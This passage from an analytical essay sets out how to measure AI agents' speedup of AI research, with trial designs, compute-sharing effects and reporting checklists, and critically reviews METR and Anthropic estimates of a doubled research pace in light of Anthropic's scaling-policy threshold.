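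But forty teams are too few to measure the effect of small quota changes. Even after adjusting for past output, a trial that varied quotas by 10% would estimate the exponent with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, which is too wide to be useful. If the lab gave half its teams 50% more chips and the other half 50% fewer, the margin would shrink to about 0.14, and the estimated speedup would be between about 1.8 and 2.6. This change would reduce the lab's output by about 3% and annoy half its teams. The lab could instead repeat smaller changes every month, but then carryover would become a problem again.

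The exponent may also change as agents spread. When σ is 0.5, the compute exponent is 0.45 for a control team with its usual 175 chips but 0.77 for a treated team with the same number, because chips are much scarcer relative to the treated team's labour. A lab that measured 0.45 before the rollout would forecast a speedup of 2.14 but get 1.70. To avoid this error, the lab should also test treated teams with as few chips as they will have after full rollout, in which case it might as well use ring-fencing.

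Munro and colleagues combine the two steps in one trial that randomises both the treatment and small changes in prices. The trial estimates the effect of treating slightly more people than at present. In the running example, when the treated share is 25%, giving agents to one more team raises that team's output by 2.33 and lowers the output of the rest of the lab by 1.05, for a net gain of 1.28.

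That figure is right for deciding whether to equip a few more teams, but it overestimates the effect of full rollout. Assuming that each of the remaining thirty teams would add 1.28 gives a forecast of 2.32 times the lab's old output, which is about 8% too high.

Both methods assume that participants affect one another only through prices or a few totals, such as the number of active suppliers. A queue for chips fits this assumption well, but researchers also affect one another by sharing code and findings, and a lab would have to estimate those benefits separately.

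### Few pools and a growing budget

The main obstacle to all these designs is that a lab has few separable pools. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomises by country, its effective sample is at most 100. Similarly, a lab with five pools has a sample of five, and a lab with one shared cluster may have a sample of one. Separate data centres can serve as ready-made pools, but only if each team normally uses just one.

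A single trial will therefore usually give a wide range, which a lab can narrow by using two methods with different weaknesses. Suppose a ring-fenced trial gives a speedup of 2.2 and an ordinary pilot corrected with job records gives 2.1. The agreement is reassuring because a leak between pools and a wrong exponent are unlikely to produce the same error. If the results are 2.2 and 3.5, the lab should look for the cause of the difference before averaging them.

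If the lab will buy more compute because of the agents, no trial design can determine the lab-wide speedup on its own. A trial can estimate the speedup at a larger budget, for instance by giving some treated teams 350 chips each. But it can't show whether the lab will double its budget, whether the chips will arrive this year, or whether they will go to research. The lab should report the speedup at the old budget and at any larger budget it expects, with its reasons for expecting it.

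### What to record and report

Many labs will run an ordinary pilot anyway because it is easier. The result can still be useful if the lab records enough for others to correct it. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and some of them cover part of the information needed for that correction.

| What to record | What it is for | Closest metric from Chan and colleagues |
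|---|---|---|
| Treated share, how the lab chose the teams, and which tools each team had | Shows which stage of the rollout the result describes | None |
| Rule for dividing chips, with any exceptions | Shows whether the gap is closer to researcher uplift or to the lab-wide speedup | None |
| Compute per team, before and during the pilot | Gives the compute ratio for the correction | Compute by activity, with no split by team |
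| Waiting times for chips and for review, before and during the pilot | Shows whether shared resources are close to their limits | None |
| Compute that agents use, and whose chips they run on | Shows a cost that the gap may leave out | Compute for internal inference |
| Control teams' output compared with their own past | Shows harm or benefit from other teams' agents | Researchers' performance |
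| Research compute budget, before and after, with reasons for changes | Shows whether the fixed-budget forecast applies | Compute as a share of research spending |

The last column has gaps because Chan and colleagues have a different purpose. They want to know how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee it, none of which requires comparing teams. They do propose software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and a lab could adapt it by adding a category for waiting, which their suggested list doesn't include.

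They suggest that a widening performance gap between researchers could be a sign of powerful AI tools. In a partial rollout where teams compete for chips, the gap also widens because control teams slow down. They also list compute budgets, alongside salaries and completed goals, as a possible measure of performance. In a pilot, that measure would count a team's extra chips as evidence that it had become more productive.

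The lab should also adjust control teams' past output for growth in its compute, which can hide a loss. If new chips add 13% to output during the pilot, a control team that lost 22% to competition for chips would appear to have lost only 12%. The lab should compare control teams' output with what their previous trend would have produced, and publish that trend.

Chan and colleagues also propose a record that the checklist should include. For each piece of AI-generated work, the company would note whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it had, and when any defects were found. Without this record, a reader can't tell how much of the speedup came from lighter review.

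Companies may not want to publish all of this. Chan and colleagues rate detailed compute figures as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and productivity to competitors, and the paper suggests reporting them confidentially to governments. A lab could give an auditor the records for each team and publish only ratios, such as the compute of treated teams relative to control teams and the change in waiting times. Readers could then correct the measured gap without learning how many chips the lab has.

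## Judging published speedup figures from Anthropic and METR

METR and Anthropic have published speedup figures that range from below 1 to about 12. AI improved a great deal between the earliest figure, from the first half of 2025, and the latest, from autumn 2026, but the figures also measure different things. Some measure one person's time on a task, and others measure the code a company merges or the rate at which its models improve. The lab-wide speedup each figure implies depends on who was sharing compute and reviewers with whom.

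### One person's tasks

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, is now mainly of historical interest because its AI tools are so out of date. Experienced open-source developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Since the developers worked on their own projects, one developer's use of AI could hardly have slowed another's work.

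A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, which makes them 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. By February 2026 METR had decided that the data were unreliable and that the true speedup was probably higher.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

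This selection can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer working without AI spends half the week on tasks that AI makes 1.2 times as fast and half on tasks that it makes three times as fast. If the developer submits only the first kind, the trial measures a speedup of 1.2, although the whole week's work goes 1.71 times as fast. The trial therefore understates the speedup, while competition for chips causes an error in the opposite direction.

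Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task took. Suppose an agent works on a task for two hours, during which the developer spends half an hour supervising it and 90 minutes on another task without AI. The AI task took either two hours or half an hour, depending on how the developer counts. This resembles the problem in the forty-team lab, but here the treated and control tasks share one person's attention, so keeping developers apart doesn't remove the interference.

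METR's next design avoided several of these difficulties. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, all participants worked on the same task with AI. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

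The 1.8 alone doesn't show whether participants competed for hardware. It is a clean estimate of what the newer model adds on this task if each participant had a separate machine, but if they shared a queue, competition could have widened the gap. Separate machines seem more likely, since other jobs on the same chips would distort the running times that participants were trying to reduce.

Even with separate machines, 1.8 is closer to researcher uplift than to a lab-wide speedup, because METR counted active human time, which may not include time spent waiting for a script to finish. If the task were typical of a lab's work, moving every team from the older model to the newer one would speed up research by a factor of 1.8^0.55, or about 1.38, on a fixed compute budget. This would be on top of any speedup from the older model, because everyone in the pilot used AI.

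A time ratio can also be much larger than the matching output ratio. If the improvement to the script grew with the square root of the time spent on it, people who were 1.8 times as fast would achieve only 1.34 times as much improvement in the same eight hours. A lab that compares its teams' output may therefore find a ratio below 1.8.

### From merged code to research pace

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This figure covers the whole company, so there is no control group for teams with AI tools to take chips from. The merged code had also passed whatever review Anthropic required at the time, so a company-wide review backlog would already have lowered the figure.

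But eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. On 8 July 2026, METR published an analysis by Thomas Kwa of what the figure implies for researcher uplift. The simplest version of the model is another Cobb-Douglas function, this time for one researcher:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Work other than coding includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If the amount of code rises eightfold and this other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. With Greenblatt's exponents, a researcher uplift of 2.83 gives a research speedup of 1.77 on fixed compute.

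Kwa finds that the estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers shift their time to bottlenecks, and coding falls from 50% of their day to about 17%. To produce eight times the code in that time, they must be writing it 23 times as fast. Other work rises by about 65%, and the uplift is 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, researchers spend more of their time coding, write code only 4.8 times as fast, and get an uplift of 2.91.

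The exponent on code has a much larger effect. Kwa sets it at 0.5, based on people's estimates that researchers spent roughly half their time coding before AI, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. For the same eightfold rise, an exponent of 0.3 gives an uplift of 1.87 and a research speedup of 1.41, while an exponent of 0.7 gives an uplift of 4.29 and a research speedup of 2.23.

The pace of AI progress also depends on the size of training runs. If a third of progress comes from making them larger, as Greenblatt assumes, a research speedup of 1.77 raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.51. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering gives an overall speedup of 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is only part of the labour and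 labour is only part of what drives progress.

Kwa's calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written before 2025, which is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, although the estimate comes from ten people and the interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which implies an uplift of 2.09. The same correction also gives an uplift of about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code.

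Kwa argues that wordier code can't explain most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and it then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times. Newer models don't seem much wordier than those of late 2025. The argument is reasonable, but people may tolerate more bloated code once they stop reading it, and Kwa concedes this could happen when uplift is high.

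Some of the code may also do little for research. It includes the small tools that nobody would have written by hand, and a good deal of it goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn revenue but don't necessarily speed up research. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Adjusting for both would leave 2.7 times as much real code, an uplift of 1.63 and a research speedup of 1.31. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

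Kwa weighs these objections and arrives at a central guess of about 2.5 for the uplift, which implies a research speedup of 1.66. An uplift above 2 looks more likely than not, but the code figures are too weak to rule out a lower one. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much of the new code is research code and how much time its researchers now spend coding.

### What Anthropic's staff report

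Anthropic's staff have given higher figures. In spring 2026, the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview put their productivity uplift at 4x. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

The two figures don't show that uplift tripled in half a year, because the surveys may have asked different questions. When the fourfold figure appeared, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, citing its sample size, framing, how finely its questions distinguished between answers, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated responses. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated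 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave the October polls little weight because people answered them with little deliberation.

METR has good reason for this caution. In its early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice, so they may not be making the same error, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

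An accurate answer could still mislead. Suppose a researcher used to spend a day setting up an experiment and now spends 40 minutes, but still waits two days for chips. The researcher could fairly report setting up experiments 12 times as fast, even though each result arrives only 1.4 times as fast.

If 12 were the true researcher uplift, Greenblatt's exponents would imply that research speeds up by a factor of 3.9 and overall AI progress by about 2.9. If compute is harder to replace (σ = 0.5), research speeds up by 2.0 and overall progress by 1.7. An uplift of four gives an overall speedup of 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponents, or 1.5 with σ = 0.5. Tripling the self-reported uplift therefore raises the implied pace of AI progress by much less than threefold, and we can't tell from the polls whether that pace has doubled.

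### METR's estimate for the whole company

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, measures how fast the company's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

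This is a before-and-after estimate for a lab where the tools are already widespread. It doesn't compare equipped teams with unequipped ones, so it avoids the partial-rollout error. If Anthropic's teams are competing for chips, waiting for reviewers or benefiting from one another's code, the rate of model improvement already reflects those effects.

This comparison avoids that error, but its estimate also includes the effects of everything else that changed at Anthropic, such as hiring, new ideas and compute. Researchers in the earlier period, between March 2024 and October 2025, already had weaker AI tools, so the comparison leaves out any speedup those tools had provided by then.

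The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models in the analysis. Other reasonable assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Most of the METR team settled on about twice the old pace, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

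When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. For example, if its models' measured scores on the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the acceleration would be only 1.4. METR also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the company's own trend may be the better guide.

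Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could also have produced some of the acceleration without AI doing any research. Epoch AI found that they started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's baseline period. If the trend became 2.5 times as steep at that point, the average over the baseline was 1.75 times the original rate. Continuing on the steeper trend would then look like an acceleration by a factor of 1.43. The one-off jump would reduce the apparent acceleration, because it makes the baseline look faster.

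METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup. For October 2026, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Because speedups multiply, that share applies to the logarithm of the total 1.9x speedup, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67.

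METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's role. One researcher described a plausible mechanism, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. This is good evidence that AI changed how people work, but it doesn't show how much AI sped up model improvement.

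Outsiders can't check the attribution. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its main conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine the reasoning behind the 1.9 but have to take the 80% largely on trust.

### Working back from a doubled pace

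One can also work backward from a doubled pace to the researcher uplift behind it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) does this with METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to convert the speedup in AI progress into a speedup in algorithmic progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. If algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, since 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If they account for half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

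Cotra then converts the algorithmic speedup into a labour uplift. Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the uplift has to be the square of the speedup, and a speedup of two to three requires an uplift of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did.

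The range of four to nine depends heavily on the exponents. The table leaves out the last adjustment and shows the uplift needed under other assumptions from the compute model.

| Assumption about labour and compute | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
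| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour exponent 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 11 | impossible | impossible |
| Research compute grows in proportion to uplift | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The entries marked impossible exceed 2.22, the highest speedup a lab can reach with a fixed compute budget when σ = 0.5. If AI really is making Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, then either compute is easier to replace than σ = 0.5 implies or research compute has grown. The required uplift is by far the smallest in the bottom row, because there the lab expands its compute along with its labour, so compute is no longer a bottleneck.

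Cotra points out that an uplift of ten is surprisingly close to the 12 in the staff polls. The match only weakly supports either figure, because the polls were very informal and slightly different exponents could just as well have given an uplift of four. The calculation also assumes that AI labour produced nearly all of the acceleration and that research compute grew no faster than before.

### Whether research compute deserves some of the credit

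Tadepalli disputes that last assumption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But that doesn't rule out faster growth in research compute, which Tadepalli expects from any lab whose researchers speed up.

Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and the lab also multiplies its research compute by *K*. With Greenblatt's exponents, research goes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports the result of applying this split to METR's 80%: AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%, with 20% unexplained.

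Tadepalli also works out what would have to be true for AI to deserve 80%. The earlier model of a growing budget, in which an uplift of *s* leads the lab to multiply its research compute by *s*^η, makes the conditions easier to follow. AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45η)

When compute grows in full proportion to uplift, η is 1 and AI's share is 55%. For the share to reach 80%, η has to be about 0.3. In Tadepalli's terms, Anthropic would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because how to divide compute is among the most important decisions a frontier lab makes. OpenAI's reallocation in August suggests that a lab can make such a change within a week.

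A sharply rising cost of compute could also keep η low. Extra research chips must be bought or taken from training and customers, and each may cost more than the last. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% if every doubling of research compute made the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive. A lab that adds chips until the next one is worth only what it costs would then have an η of about 0.29. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, AI's share would stay below 75% even if each doubling made the next chip four times as expensive, because faster researchers make extra chips so valuable that the lab buys them anyway.

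The 80% could also be correct if labour mattered far more than compute. Barlark says this would require a 90–10 split between labour and compute, although the simple formula above requires only 80–20 when η is 1. Either split would put labour's exponent well above Greenblatt's 0.55, and Tadepalli considers such a split implausible. Epoch AI's estimate that labs spend less on staff than on research compute also suggests that the exponent is below 0.55.

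Anthropic's accounts offer some evidence that it was willing to pay for more compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third. Since Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, its budget wasn't fixed. But much of that compute may have gone to customers, and the total doesn't show whether research compute grew any faster than it would have without AI. The compute-allocation figures that Anthropic wants to make public would answer much of this question if they covered research compute back to 2024.

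The interviews also suggest that compute mattered. Barlark quotes one researcher who said they were limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. But METR expected no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months. Both can be true if Anthropic keeps adding chips, which is how Tadepalli reads METR's finding. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR assumed Anthropic would add chips.

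Part of the disagreement is over what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added research chips only because its agents had made them more useful, METR could reasonably credit AI with the added chips' effect, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so. The 80% would then include the effect of the larger compute budget. Tadepalli's 44% is the part that came from faster researchers, which is closer to the lab-wide speedup on a fixed budget.

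An acceleration of 1.9 with AI's share at 80% gives a speedup of 1.67. If research compute grew in proportion to uplift and the 80% includes the effect of that growth, the agents alone would have produced a speedup of 1.67^0.55, or 1.33. Someone deciding whether to cap research compute needs to know which figure is right, because under Tadepalli's account a cap would remove a large part of the acceleration.

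Tadepalli's argument about the incentive is convincing, but the 44% comes from a model rather than from Anthropic's records. The model assumes that the company adjusted fully and that the price per chip did not rise as it added more chips, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. AI's direct share is therefore probably between 44% and 80%.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

How much of a speedup is credited to AI affects whether Anthropic has met the doubling threshold in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic has to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling also has to be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

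Under that second condition, extra research compute could count against meeting the threshold even if Anthropic added it because of AI. The table shows how much AI alone would have sped up progress at three of METR's estimates of the overall pace.

| Overall pace | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
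| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.28 | 1.57 |

The policy may require AI alone to double the pace. The overall pace would then have to reach about 2.4 times the baseline if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, or 4.8 times if it accounts for 44%. If the policy requires only that the overall pace double with AI as the main cause, METR's judgement that the pace has roughly doubled comes close to meeting the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On Tadepalli's figures, AI would be the largest single cause but would account for less than half of the acceleration.

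The choice of baseline could also change the ratio. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that part of this period may have been slow for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would lower the ratio. But any help from AI during that period made METR's baseline faster than the policy's definition calls for.

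By August, Anthropic's own estimates were close to the threshold of a twofold speedup. Its public risk report put the speedup below two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. An estimate with uncertainty as wide as METR's can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so treating the threshold as a sharp cutoff would give far too much weight to small choices in the analysis.

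In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold. It amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough, but the announcement is therefore not evidence that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace. A forecast of a doubling also depends on an assumption about how much research compute the company will add.
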